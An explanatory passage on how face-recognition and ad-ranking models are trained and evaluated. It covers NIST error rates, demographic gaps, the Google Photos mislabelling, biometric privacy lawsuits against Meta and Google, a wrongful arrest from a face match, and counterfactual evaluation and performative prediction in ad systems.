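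Most random triplets are that easy, so the engineers looked for harder ones in batches of about 1,800 faces. Searching the whole training set for the hardest cases would have been impractical. Mislabelled faces would also have dominated the results, because a picture of Ana with somebody else's name on it would seem to show a stranger who looks exactly like her. Even within a batch, always choosing the closest stranger could make the network give every face the same output. The engineers therefore preferred strangers' faces that were further from the anchor than the matching picture, but still inside the margin.

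Deng (2018), in *ArcFace*, went back to classification and built a margin into it. Each person in the training data has a direction, called a class centre, and the loss depends on the angle between a face's embedding and each centre:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)} + \sum_{j\neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

Here $\theta_y$ is the angle to the right person's centre, $\theta_j$ is the angle to another person's, $s$ is a scaling factor and $m$ is the margin. Suppose a face lies 40° from its own centre and 60° from the only other person's, with $s = 10$. Without a margin, the right person gets a probability of 93% and the loss is 0.07. With a margin of 30°, the formula treats the 40° as 70°. The probability drops to 17% and the loss rises to 1.77, so training keeps pulling the face towards its own centre even though it was already classified correctly. This makes each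 person's cluster tighter, which helps with people who weren't in the training data.

*Towards Fair Face Verification* (2023) describes ArcFace as widely used, and *On Training Targets and Activation Functions for Deep Representation Learning* (2022) applies the same loss to recognising people by their voices. It is harder to establish which losses the leading commercial systems use today, because developers treat their methods as intellectual property and the main public tests measure only the systems' outputs.

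### What the losses leave out

All of these losses are computed from cropped faces with identity labels. They train a network to place pictures of one person close together and pictures of different people further apart. As with the honest and fraudulent shoe ads, two training examples with the same crops and labels change the weights in the same way, even if one person posed for the camera and the other didn't know it was there. The losses don't account for who is asking for a match, whether the person agreed, or whether the match will be used to sort a family album or check faces at a stadium gate.

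Cropping removes most of the scene before the picture reaches the network, and the loss then trains the network to discard much of what remains. A photo of Ana laughing at a party and one of her crying at a funeral should have nearly the same embedding. Taigman and colleagues list expression, along with pose and lighting, among the things that shouldn't affect an ideal face representation. This is right for recognising Ana, but it makes the embedding a poor basis for judging whether she would want the picture found.

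Leaving people who object out of the training data would do little to protect them, because the networks work on people they weren't trained on. Schroff and colleagues tested theirs on about a million images of people who didn't appear in the training set. A service can protect an objector by keeping her face out of the gallery, the collection of stored faces it searches, since a search can't correctly name someone who isn't there. Consent is therefore mainly a matter for the rules for using the model, and adding a term to the loss would be an odd way to enforce it.

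### How well current systems match faces

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tests face recognition algorithms from developers around the world. In the June talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) showed results from searching for his own 2004 portrait in a gallery with 12 million other people, using photos of himself from other years. Recent algorithms ranked the portrait first, with a high score, even when the search photo showed him in shadow or in full profile.

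Grother compared algorithms on two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 gave strong matches. This demonstration used only one man's face, but NIST's benchmarks also show broad gains. The 97% figure that made news in 2014 therefore doesn't show what a good system can do now.

The remaining errors come mainly from very poor images, long-term ageing, children and injuries. Errors with children matter more in a family album than at an airport gate. In one test on border photos, a 2024 algorithm failed to find 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys ten years after their first picture, which was taken in their early teens. A photo service may do better, because an album usually has pictures from the years in between, and the software can link each one to the next.

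### One model in different galleries

A threshold produces two error rates. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between pictures of different people that the system accepts as a match. The miss rate is the share of comparisons between pictures of the same person that it rejects. A stricter threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the miss rate. Grother describes the threshold as a policy that the system's owner chooses.

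NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* gives the usual formula for what happens in a search. If the person in the photo isn't in a gallery of $N$ people, and each comparison has a false match rate of $r$, then

$$\text{chance of at least one false match} = 1-(1-r)^N$$

The expected number of false matches is $N \times r$. With a rate of one in a million, the results are:

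| People in the gallery | Expected false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically 100% |

Among 500 friends, one such search in 2,000 returns a wrong person. Among a billion faces, every search returns about a thousand wrong people. To make false matches as rare in the billion-face search as they are among friends, the owner would need a threshold that lets through only one false match in 2 trillion comparisons, and the system would miss more genuine matches. The model's weights and training loss are the same in every row of the table.

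The formula assumes that a search consists of $N$ independent comparisons, but NIST warns that some algorithms don't work this way. Some adjust their scores to the gallery, and others index the faces and compare only some of them. For some algorithms, the rate of false alarms stays roughly flat as the gallery grows. The prediction of a thousand wrong people may therefore not hold for a particular product.

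The formula is probably too optimistic for a family album, because friends and relatives resemble each other more than random strangers do. Apple puts the chance of a false match in its Face ID phone lock at about one in a million, but says it is higher for twins, siblings who look like the owner and children under 13. Very small faces can also cause false matches. Grother shows that comparisons with a face of only 32 by 24 pixels can give high scores for different people, and the strangers in the background of Maya's party photos may be about that small.

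Grouping the faces in a library also takes more comparisons than searching it once. A collection of 12,000 faces contains about 72 million pairs. If nearly all of those pairs show different people, a false match rate of one in a million would wrongly link about 72 of them, and one bad link can merge two people's groups.

The share of matches that are wrong depends on how many of the people photographed are in the gallery, as well as on the gallery's size. In NIST's example, a casino stores the faces of 500 known cheats and compares them with 10,000 visitors a day. At a false match rate of one in a million, it can expect five false alarms a day. If one real cheat walks in and the system recognises him, five of the six alarms are still wrong. If Maya's album has 10,000 faces, of which 9,000 belong to her 500 friends, the 1,000 strangers can be expected to produce about half a false match in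 total, against thousands of correct ones. The model, threshold and gallery size are the same as in the casino, but most of the people in her photos are in the gallery, unlike most of the casino's visitors.

A similarity score therefore can't be read as the probability that two photos show the same person, and NIST says so explicitly. This makes it different from a calibrated click prediction, which can be read as a probability. The harm from an error also depends on the use. Maya can fix a wrong name with a tap, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US after mistaken matches.

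### How averages hide differences between groups

The benchmark that Facebook and Google used in 2014 and 2015 consisted of celebrity photos, and about 75% of the celebrities were men. If a system makes errors on 2% of the men and 6% of the women in such a test, its average error rate is 3%. If a new version makes errors on 1% of the men and 8% of the women, the average falls to 2.75%, even though the error rate for women has risen by a third.

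A training loss is also an average over examples, so a small group has less weight in it, and can have even less when the examples are pairs of faces. If a group supplies 5% of the training faces, both faces in a random pair come from that group only 0.25% of the time. For a group that supplies 60%, the figure is 36%. The network is therefore trained far less on telling members of the smaller group apart. Choosing hard examples, such as pairs of different people who look alike, offsets some of this because those people often belong to the same group.

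*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, brought such gaps to public attention. They assembled photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, classified them by skin type and sex, and ran them through three commercial products that guess a person's gender. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Because the products only sorted faces into two categories, these error rates don't show how often a system confuses one woman with another. According to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of ‘bias’ in facial biometrics*, NIST's 2019 report urged caution in drawing conclusions from such studies.

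In that report, NIST tested matching directly and found that most algorithms performed differently across groups. False match rates were generally higher for women, for East Asian and African people, and for the old and the very young. NIST has kept the test running since. According to its *FRTE Demographics*, the test compares good frontal portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. This makes the test harder and more informative, because hardly any system would confuse an elderly Polish man with a young Nigerian woman. Each algorithm has one threshold, set to give three false matches in 100,000 comparisons overall.

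The results for a 2023 algorithm from the company Innovatrics differ widely between groups, which that overall figure doesn't show. The last column applies NIST's rates to a gallery of 500 people, all from the same group as the person in the photo.

| Group | False match rate | Expected false matches among 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20–35 | 1 in 16,000 | 0.03 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | 1 in 200 | 2.5 |
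| Nigerian women over 65 | 1 in 72 | 6.9 |

A developer could truthfully advertise the overall rate to all of them, even though the system would be nearly useless for the Nigerian women at that threshold.

In December 2025 NIST updated its explanation of a separate test, which searches a gallery of about 350,000 people photographed at border crossings. The gallery and the search photos cover both sexes and four regions of birth. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who aren't in the gallery produce a false match. In one case NIST highlights, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times higher, or roughly 40% of searches. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for East European women.

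Part of the 200-fold gap arises because the gallery holds 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women, which creates more chances for a false match. Dividing by 3.4 leaves a gap of about 60-fold, which reflects how poorly that algorithm tells East Asian women apart. NIST warns against applying these search results to other galleries. The test also uses official photos of adults, so it doesn't measure the error rate for children in phone snapshots.

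False matches and misses tend to have different causes. Misses often begin with the photograph, for example when dark skin is underexposed or when a camera at a fixed height catches a tall person at an angle. Better photography can fix these. False matches between members of the same group occur even in excellent portraits. NIST attributes the differences in false match rates between groups to developers not using diverse training data and not training their algorithms to equalise those rates. Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which supports the training-data explanation.

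Training networks to tell faces apart doesn't have to produce these gaps. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* says that NIST's 2019 report named six suppliers of search algorithms with undetectable differences in false positives. The association represents the industry, but NIST also reports that other developers have reduced their gaps since then. An owner who can't replace an uneven algorithm can set the threshold for the group with the most false matches. Because a system usually can't adjust the threshold to the person in the photo, the stricter setting applies to everyone and increases the number of misses.

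### When a user's answer becomes a label

Taigman and colleagues used identity labels made by people, who typically get about 3% wrong. In a set of 4.4 million faces, that would be roughly 130,000 errors. A photo service can collect labels more cheaply from ordinary use. When Maya confirms that a face is Ana's, she provides a matching pair for the triplet loss or a new example for a classifier. If she rejects the suggestion, she provides a pair of different people who look alike, the kind of hard example Google's engineers sought.

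Her answers about Ana are probably accurate. Grother notes that people may do better than software on faces they know well, although software is far better on strangers. Her answers about Ana's cousin, whom she met once, deserve less trust, but both sets of answers enter the training data as the same kind of label.

Labels that users supply also over-represent some people. Everyone in Facebook's 2014 training set had between 800 and 1,200 labelled pictures, so the set left out anyone who avoids cameras or whose friends don't tag photos. When the researchers kept the same people but trained on only 10% of the images, the network misnamed 20.7% of test faces, up from 8.7%. Google's larger set was less selective about how many pictures each person had, averaging 12 to 25.

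The threshold for suggesting a match also affects which labels the service collects, because users answer only about pairs it suggests. Suppose an album has 1,000 matching pairs of pictures of adults and 1,000 of children, and the service suggests 95% of the adult pairs and 80% of the child pairs. If the user confirms every correct suggestion, the service gains 950 labels for adults and 800 for children. If the company judges the system by how often users accept its suggestions, the system will look equally good for both groups, because the acceptance rate excludes matching pairs that the service didn't suggest.

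The missing pairs would also teach the network the most. Suppose a stranger's face is at a distance of 0.9 from the anchor. A confirmed pair at a distance of 0.4 then has a triplet loss of zero, so it doesn't change the network. A pair that the service missed, at a distance of 1.3, would have a loss of 0.6. Training only on confirmed pairs therefore gives the network mostly examples it already handles well.

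Users can supply some of the missing labels by merging two groups that belong to one person, as Google Photos allows. But someone has to notice the split and bother to fix it. The service could also ask users about a small random sample of pairs of faces that fall outside the threshold. Most of the answers would be "different", and users would find many of the questions silly, but this is the only way the service can estimate from users' answers how many matches it misses.

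## Wrong labels, unequal harm and uses without consent

A photo service also labels what its pictures show, and some wrong labels do far more harm than others. Google released Google Photos as a separate app in May 2015. On 28 June, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer, noticed that the app had begun sorting his pictures by their contents. It had recognised his brother's graduation, according to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015). It had also filed pictures of him and a friend, both Black, under "Gorillas".

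Alciné posted a screenshot on Twitter. About two hours later, Yonatan Zunger, Google's chief architect of social, asked Alciné for permission to examine his account data, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. Zunger called the error "100% not OK" and Google said it was "appalled", according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* (2015). Google then stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla.

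Zunger also said, according to NDTV, that obscured faces can cause such errors and that different skin tones and lighting need different contrast processing. He added that the software had previously tagged people of all races as dogs.

WIRED found the block on the label still in place in 2018. The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) described a test of several companies' photo tools on 44 images of people, animals and objects. According to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023), Google Photos found the cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although some of the pictures showed primates. Forty-four images are too few to measure an error rate, but Google confirmed that it had turned the labels off and said that their benefit didn't outweigh the risk of harm.

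In 2024, Google began adding search based on its Gemini models to Google Photos, where nearly half a billion people a month were already using search. The newer search accepts descriptions in everyday language, so a block on a few labels may not work the same way. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test since 2024.

Facebook made a similar mistake in a different product. In 2021 it apologised after people who had watched a video of Black men received an automated prompt to keep seeing videos about "Primates". Facebook turned off the recommendation feature that produced the prompt.

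### Putting a price on each mistake

Russell had the Google case in mind when he objected to loss functions that weight all errors equally. He thinks Google probably used one, in which case labeling a person a gorilla counted as no worse an error than labeling a terrier a spaniel.

The standard repair is a cost matrix, a table with a cost for every combination of true label and assigned label. Suppose that calling a person an animal costs 1,000, calling an animal a person costs 1, and correct labels cost nothing. If $q$ is the probability that a photo shows a person, the label "animal" has an expected cost of $1000q$ and the label "person" has an expected cost of $1-q$. "Animal" is the cheaper label when

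$$1000q < 1-q, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad q < \frac{1}{1001} \approx 0.001$$

With equal costs, the software would choose "animal" whenever $q$ was below 0.5.

The software can also give no label. A missing label makes a photo harder to find, so suppose that it costs 0.05.

| Probability of a person | Expected cost of "animal" | Expected cost of "person" | Cost of no label | Cheapest choice |
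|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.05 | "animal" |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 | no label |
| 10% | 100 | 0.90 | 0.05 | no label |
| 99% | 990 | 0.01 | 0.05 | "person" |

The software now uses "person" only when it assigns that label a probability of at least 95%, and "animal" only at 99.995% or above. It leaves everything in between unlabelled. Google's block is the extreme version of this rule, which treats labelling a person as an animal as so harmful that no probability of a person is low enough to allow the label.

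The extreme version is easier to defend than it looks. To rely on a figure of 99.995%, engineers have to know that at most one in 20,000 of the photos with such scores shows a person. To be 95% confident of that, they would need to check about 60,000 of those photos and find no people. Google could certainly do this for one label, but it would be a lot of work for the small benefit of letting people search for their gorilla pictures.

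A service can account for the unequal harm of different errors after training, instead of in the training loss. Training with log loss favors accurate probabilities, and the service's decision rule can then apply the cost matrix to them. This narrows Russell's point, because a loss that treats all errors alike does limited damage if somebody accounts for the unequal harm later. Google's block was a crude way of doing so.

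Adding the costs during training helps when the network can't get everything right, because it affects which errors remain. Hummel and McAfee gave the same reason for using a loss that reflects the ad auction. One method is to penalise the network for the expected cost of its answer. If a photo shows a person and the network gives 95% to "statue", at a cost of 1, the penalty is 0.95. If the 95% goes to "gorilla", at a cost of 1,000, the penalty is 950.

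### Too few photos of Black people

The usual rival explanation is that the training data contained too few photos of Black people. The Alignment Forum post *Book Review: The Alignment Problem by Brian Christian* states this as fact and says the good solution is to add more. This is a plausible guess, since gaps in training data also seem to explain much of the difference in face-matching errors between groups. But outsiders can't confirm it because Google has not disclosed what data it used to train the network.

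Google's engineers could have tested the two explanations, for example by checking the probabilities behind the wrong label. Suppose the network gave Alciné's picture a 30% chance of showing a person and a 60% chance of showing a gorilla. A rule that considered how harmful each possible mistake would be would have withheld the label, so the main fault would be the lack of such a rule. If the network gave "person" only 0.001%, the same rule would have allowed the label, and the fault would be in what the network had learned.

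They could also have retrained the network on more photos of Black people without changing the loss. If the error had then become as rare for Black people as for white people, the data would explain the disparity. Zunger's remark about dogs suggests that the data can't be the whole explanation. If the software used to mistake people of all races for animals, the confusion wasn't confined to Black people, and this case was so much worse because of what the label meant.

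Both explanations are probably partly right, and neither repair is enough alone. If a service held a billion photos of Black people and wrongly applied the label to one in 100,000, it would mislabel 10,000 photos. Better data might reduce the rate to one in 10 million, but 100 photos would still be mislabeled, and the people in them would have reason to be appalled.

A cost matrix on top of poor data is unfair in a different way. Suppose 99% of photos of white people reach the 95% confidence needed for the label "person", but only 90% of photos of Black people do. The service will insult almost nobody, but it will leave photos of Black people unlabelled ten times as often, making those photos harder for their owners to search for.

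### Why nobody writes out the whole matrix

A cost matrix for two labels covers two kinds of mistake. With 10,000 labels, it covers $10{,}000 \times 9{,}999$, or nearly 100 million. A person who rated the severity of one mistake every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need about 32 years. Engineers can shorten the job by sorting the labels into groups, such as people, animals and vehicles, and rating mistakes between groups. Twenty groups would need only 380 ratings.

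Grouping works only if the mistakes within each group are about equally bad, and the true label often doesn't determine how bad a mistake is. The parents of a white toddler might laugh if an app called her a seal. "Gorilla" is a slur when applied to Black people because racists have used it that way for centuries. The true label is "person" in both cases, so the matrix can't distinguish between these people. It could if the software first classified everybody by race, but that would create new ways to insult people and new sensitive data to protect.

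If photo-labeling software followed Russell's idea of machines that are uncertain about what people want, it would sometimes ask its designers which of two mistakes is worse, and it would decline to label some images. Suppose an untested wrong label has a 1% chance of being a serious insult, with a loss of 1,000, and a 99% chance of being harmless, with a loss of 1. The expected loss from a wrong label is then about 11. If giving no label has a loss of 0.05, the software should use the label only when the chance of being wrong is below about 0.45%. If it knew the mistake was harmless, it could accept a 5% chance of being wrong.

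That seems better than assuming that every mistake is harmless until a user complains. But somebody has to supply the 1%, and they need to know enough about people and history to see that "gorilla" should get a much higher figure than "spaniel".

### Year in Review

Some harmful choices involve no wrong label. In late 2014 Facebook invited its users to share a "Year in Review", a set of their pictures from the past twelve months. The web designer Eric Meyer had avoided making one because his six-year-old daughter, Rebecca, had died that year. Facebook put a preview in his feed anyway. It showed Rebecca's face surrounded by drawings of people dancing at a party, with a cheerful line about what his year had looked like.

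Meyer described this on his blog on 24 December, in a post called "Inadvertent Algorithmic Cruelty". The software had made a reasonable choice of the picture that mattered most in his year. A perfect image classifier would have found a smiling girl in it, so no penalty for wrong labels would have changed the result. The software had no representation of what had happened to her.

Facebook could have tried to find the missing fact, for example by looking for condolences among the comments, but it would have missed some deaths, along with divorces and illnesses that nobody had mentioned online. Meyer suggested a simpler approach, in which Facebook would ask people whether they wanted to see a preview and leave the picture out until they said yes. This requires no model of grief, but it reduces sharing somewhat because some people who would have enjoyed the preview will ignore the question.

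The Facebook manager responsible for the feature apologised. Meyer didn't think anyone had meant to hurt him, and pointed out that the feature worked well for most people. But if one user in 1,000 had a year like his, a preview shown to 100 million users would reach 100,000 people in his position.

### Whose face it is

Facebook could have asked Meyer because he had an account, but face recognition also affects people who have no relationship with the company. Facebook introduced Tag Suggestions in 2010 and 2011 and turned it on by default. It used stored templates of users' faces, made from photos in which people had tagged them.

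The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers scans of "face geometry". Before collecting one, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one.

Facebook users in Illinois sued in 2015, and Facebook argued that they had suffered no real injury. In 2019 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, rejected that argument, holding that making a face template without consent invades a person's private affairs. This harm doesn't depend on an error, since a correct match invades a person's privacy at least as much as a wrong one.

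Facebook agreed to pay $550 million, then raised the sum to $650 million after the judge questioned whether it was enough. He approved the settlement in February 2021. About 1.6 million people claimed a share, and each could expect at least $345. The settlement came to less than $100 for each of the roughly seven million people it covered, or about a tenth of the minimum the law sets for one violation.

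People without accounts had less success in court. Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends had uploaded pictures of him. Facebook's software had to convert every face in a new photo into numbers before it could tell whether the face matched a user's template. A system like this has to process the faces of people who haven't agreed, even if it searches only for people who have. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled against Zellmer because the numbers computed from a non-user's face couldn't identify that person.

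Texas has its own law, which only the state attorney general can enforce, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The attorney general sued Meta in February 2022 over Tag Suggestions, and in July 2024 Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion over five years. Together, the Illinois and Texas settlements come to $2.05 billion, about 1.2% of Meta's revenue in 2024. Settlements of that size make a feature like Tag Suggestions a bad investment but hardly threaten the company.

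Google faced similar claims over the face groups in Google Photos. It settled a case in Illinois for $100 million in 2022. In 2025 it agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion, a sum that also covered claims about location tracking and private browsing.

### Meta's withdrawal and return

On 2 November 2021 Meta announced that it would shut down Facebook's face recognition system and delete the templates of more than a billion people. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in by then. The company cited growing social concerns and the lack of clear rules from regulators.

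Meta deleted the gallery but could easily build a new one, because it kept the software and people's photos and names stayed on Facebook. In October 2024 Meta announced a test of face recognition to detect scam ads that use celebrities' faces. The software compares the face in a suspicious ad with the celebrity's profile pictures, and Meta says it deletes the resulting face data immediately. This is one of the easiest uses of face matching to defend, but Meta enrolled public figures without asking them first, though it let them opt out.

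Smart glasses are a larger step. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta planned to add face recognition to its Ray-Ban glasses, under the internal name "Name Tag". The plans, summarised in MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026), would let the wearer look at somebody and get information about them from Meta's AI assistant. Meta was considering recognising two groups: people the wearer already knew through a Meta platform, and strangers with a public account on a service such as Instagram. Including the second group would make the gallery much larger, which would raise the chance of a false match at any given threshold.

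The feature could help blind people, who often can't tell who has walked into a room. Meta had planned to offer it first at a conference for the blind, but didn't. An internal memo from May 2025 proposed launching it while critical civil society groups "would have their resources focused on other concerns", which is hard to read charitably.

In June 2026 WIRED reported that parts of Meta's face-recognition system for its smart glasses were already in the Meta AI app, which people use with the glasses and which was on more than 50 million phones. Meta had added the core components as early as January but had not turned them on (Horne, 2026, *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*). The code would have turned photographed faces into templates and compared them with a database on the phone. If it didn't recognise a face, it would have cropped, indexed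 and stored the picture for later processing (PetaPixel, 2026, *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App*). Facebook's software had processed a stranger's face only when somebody uploaded a photo, whereas the glasses could have led to a face being processed just because the person walked past a wearer.

Meta removed the code one day after the report, according to WIRED's follow-up, *Meta Deletes Face-Recognition System From Its Smart Glasses App After WIRED Report*. Andy Stone called the feature exploratory and said, "No final decision has been made on what to do here, if anything." WIRED's evidence establishes what the code could have done, but not that Meta ever collected a face with it. Meta wouldn't answer questions about whether it had already built the database.

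In September 2026 two parents and their children, in Illinois and California, sued Meta over the unreleased software, according to AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*. Two days later The News International's *Meta sued in class-action lawsuit over using Facebook, Instagram photos* (2026) described a proposed federal class action, which may well be the same case. The plaintiffs accuse Meta of taking millions of photos from Facebook and Instagram without consent for its smart-glasses technology. No court has yet ruled on the claim, but if it is true, people who posted holiday pictures for their friends helped to build a tool for identifying them in the street.

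In a separate suit over ordinary recordings, more than 70 people who bought or owned Meta's glasses, or appeared in recordings from them, allege that contract workers training AI saw intimate images. Meta denies the allegations and says it filters the data to help remove identifying information, according to L.A. Times' *Meta’s new wearables bring an AI agent, cameras and fresh privacy concerns* (2026). Two US senators, Ron Wyden and Edward Markey, have asked Meta whether the glasses blur faces for certain AI features and when employees or contractors can see the footage. They requested answers by 26 November 2026, according to Engadget's *Senators are looking into 'serious privacy risks' with Meta's AI glasses* (2026).

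Google chose a different rule for its own glasses, which it scheduled for release on 10 December 2026. It prohibits face recognition on the platform and says the paired phone hides bystanders' faces before any image reaches Gemini. Biometric Update's *Google’s AI glasses raise questions about enforcing biometric privacy protections* points out that other companies' apps can also access the camera. Google's documentation describes no technical control that stops such an app from identifying someone. The prohibition may therefore depend on Google catching apps that break it.

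No single manufacturer can prevent people from being identified without their consent by leaving face recognition out of its own products. In 2024 two Harvard students identified strangers on the Boston subway, using Meta's glasses only as a camera and searching for the faces with PimEyes, a service from another company.

### When police use a match as evidence

Robert Williams had given his photograph to the state of Michigan to get a driving licence. In October 2018 somebody stole watches from a shop in Detroit, and the police obtained a poor-quality still from the shop's security video. The Michigan State Police searched for the face in a database that included licence photos, and the search returned an old picture of Williams. Detroit police put his picture in a six-photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not seen the theft in person, and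 she picked him.

In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters. They held him for about 30 hours. He was innocent, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

The line-up added almost nothing to the evidence from the match. Suppose a search of millions of licence photos finds 20 people who look about equally like the thief in the video, and one of them is the thief. Each has a 5% chance of being guilty. Suppose also that someone who knows the thief only from the same video would pick him from a line-up 80% of the time, and would pick a close lookalike 70% of the time. If she picks the man the police suspect, his probability of guilt rises from 5% to only 5.7%. The rise is small because she and the software both chose him for his resemblance to the man in the video.

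Evidence that didn't depend on his face would have been far more useful. A fingerprint match that was 100 times as likely for the thief as for an innocent man would have raised the probability that he was the thief from 5% to 84%. If police had found that his phone was in another city at the time, they could have avoided arresting him.

The search result carried a notice that it was only an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest. Williams sued, and in June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face recognition result, or because a witness picked the person from a line-up that came directly from such a result.

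## When predictions change the data and the people they are about

Robert Williams was in the Detroit line-up only because a face recognition search had already returned his photo, so the software partly determined the witness's choice. Ad systems constantly affect their own data in a similar way, because they record clicks only on the ads they show.

### An ad that never gets a second trial

Suppose ad A has a long record and a true click rate of 3%. Ad B is new, its true rate is 5%, and the system gives it a trial of 100 showings. B should get about five clicks, but there is a 12% chance that it gets two or fewer. If that happens, a system that always shows the ad with the best record will show only A from then on. It collects no more data on B, so it never corrects its low estimate of B's click rate. Every million showings then produce about 30,000 clicks instead of the 50,000 that B would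 get.

This doesn't show up in the log. The model predicts 3% for A and 3% of people click A, so the predictions are calibrated, and more data only makes them more precise. Overestimates, by contrast, get corrected. If B's true rate were 2%, it would have a 14% chance of getting four or more clicks in its trial, but the system would then show it widely, and the new data would soon lower the estimate. So although the ads that win auctions tend to have overestimated click rates, the errors that last tend to be underestimates for ads that nobody sees.

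The usual remedy is exploration, which means sometimes showing an ad that doesn't look best in order to learn about it. Giving B 1% of the next 100,000 showings would provide 1,000 more, enough to measure its click rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. If B is as poor as it looked, with a rate of 2%, giving it 1% of a million showings loses 100 clicks out of 30,000. If its rate is 5%, finding that out could gain up to 20,000 clicks per million showings.

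Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, describe exploration in the ad system of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They note that the results for one ad also tell engineers something about similar ads, which makes learning faster than in the example above. They also think some ad placement rules aren't worth exploring, for instance because they attract fraud. The platform loses a few clicks when it explores, but the people who see the experimental ads bear some of the burden too.

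### What a log can answer

Engineers often want to know how a system would have performed under a rule they haven't tried. A live test is the most direct way to find out, but according to Bottou and colleagues it typically takes a couple of months and needs a finished version of the change. Using existing logs takes less time and work, but it can easily lead to wrong conclusions.

For example, the researchers took 4,000 Bing result pages with at least two ads above the search results and counted clicks on the second ad. They grouped the pages by the click rate the model had predicted for the top ad, and then by the rate it had predicted for the second ad.

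| Predicted rate for the second ad | Clicks on it when the top ad's prediction was low | Clicks on it when the top ad's prediction was high |
|---|---|---|
| All pages | 6.2% | 7.5% |
| Low | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| High | 18.1% | 15.6% |

Across all pages, a popular top ad seems to help the ad below it, but within each narrower group it seems to hurt that ad. This is probably because people who are shopping click more ads in every position, so popular top ads and clicks on the second ad tend to occur together. All of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the table is more useful as a warning about combining the groups than as evidence of an effect.

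Suppose popular top ads draw clicks away from the ads below them. A model that accounted for this would predict clicks more accurately. It would also lower the scores of second ads on shopping searches, and some of those ads would drop to the side of the page, where fewer people click. Bottou and colleagues expect that the more accurate model would probably reduce clicks and revenue, at least until somebody retuned the auction.

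Random choices avoid this confusion because they don't depend on what the searcher wanted. Suppose a system picks ad A 90% of the time and ad B 10% of the time, at random, and 10,000 showings bring 270 clicks on A and 50 on B. To estimate the click rate under a different rule, engineers can reweight the log. In simplified form, the estimate is

$$\hat{Y} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\frac{P^*(a_i)}{P(a_i)}$$

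Here $y_i$ is 1 if showing $i$ led to a click and 0 if not, $P(a_i)$ is the probability that the system would choose the ad it showed, and $P^*(a_i)$ is that probability under the new rule. If the new rule is an even split, each click on A counts for $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ and each click on B counts for $0.5/0.1 = 5$. The estimate is $(150 + 250)/10{,}000$, or 4%, which is correct for an even mix of a 3% ad and a 5% ad.

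If the system had never shown B, no weighting could recover its click rate. If it had shown B once in 1,000 times, each click on B would count 500 times, and a couple of chance clicks would badly distort the estimate. Bottou and colleagues therefore drop the showings with extreme weights and calculate how much leaving them out could change the estimate. This tells them whether they need more data of the same kind or more exploration.

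The researchers tested the method on Bing's "reserve", the minimum score an ad needs to appear above the search results. For five weeks, the system multiplied this minimum by a random number on each page, usually between 0.52 and 1.74. The researchers used the resulting 22 million pages to estimate what would happen if Bing lowered the minimum by about 18%. The estimates closely matched the results from a separate group of pages that used the lower minimum. The randomisation put slightly more ads above the search results but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

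This is good evidence that a little randomness can fill gaps in an ad log at low cost. But the method assumes that one page has no effect on the next. The experiment randomised pages instead of people, so it couldn't show how somebody would change after a month of seeing more ads. Bottou and colleagues acknowledge that each page slightly changes a user's satisfaction and that the effects become measurable after a few weeks.

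### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general theory of predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Ordinary training assumes that examples come from a fixed source. In performative prediction, the source depends on the model in use. Write $\theta$ for the model's weights, $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of examples that arises when people use the model, and $\ell(Z;\theta)$ for its loss on an example $Z$. The average loss, called the performative risk, is

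$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

The weights appear twice in this formula, so a model can reduce the risk either by predicting the outcomes better or by bringing about outcomes that are easier to predict.

Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining. Each round fits a new model to the data that the previous model produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

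A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it causes returns the same model. No other model would fit that data better.

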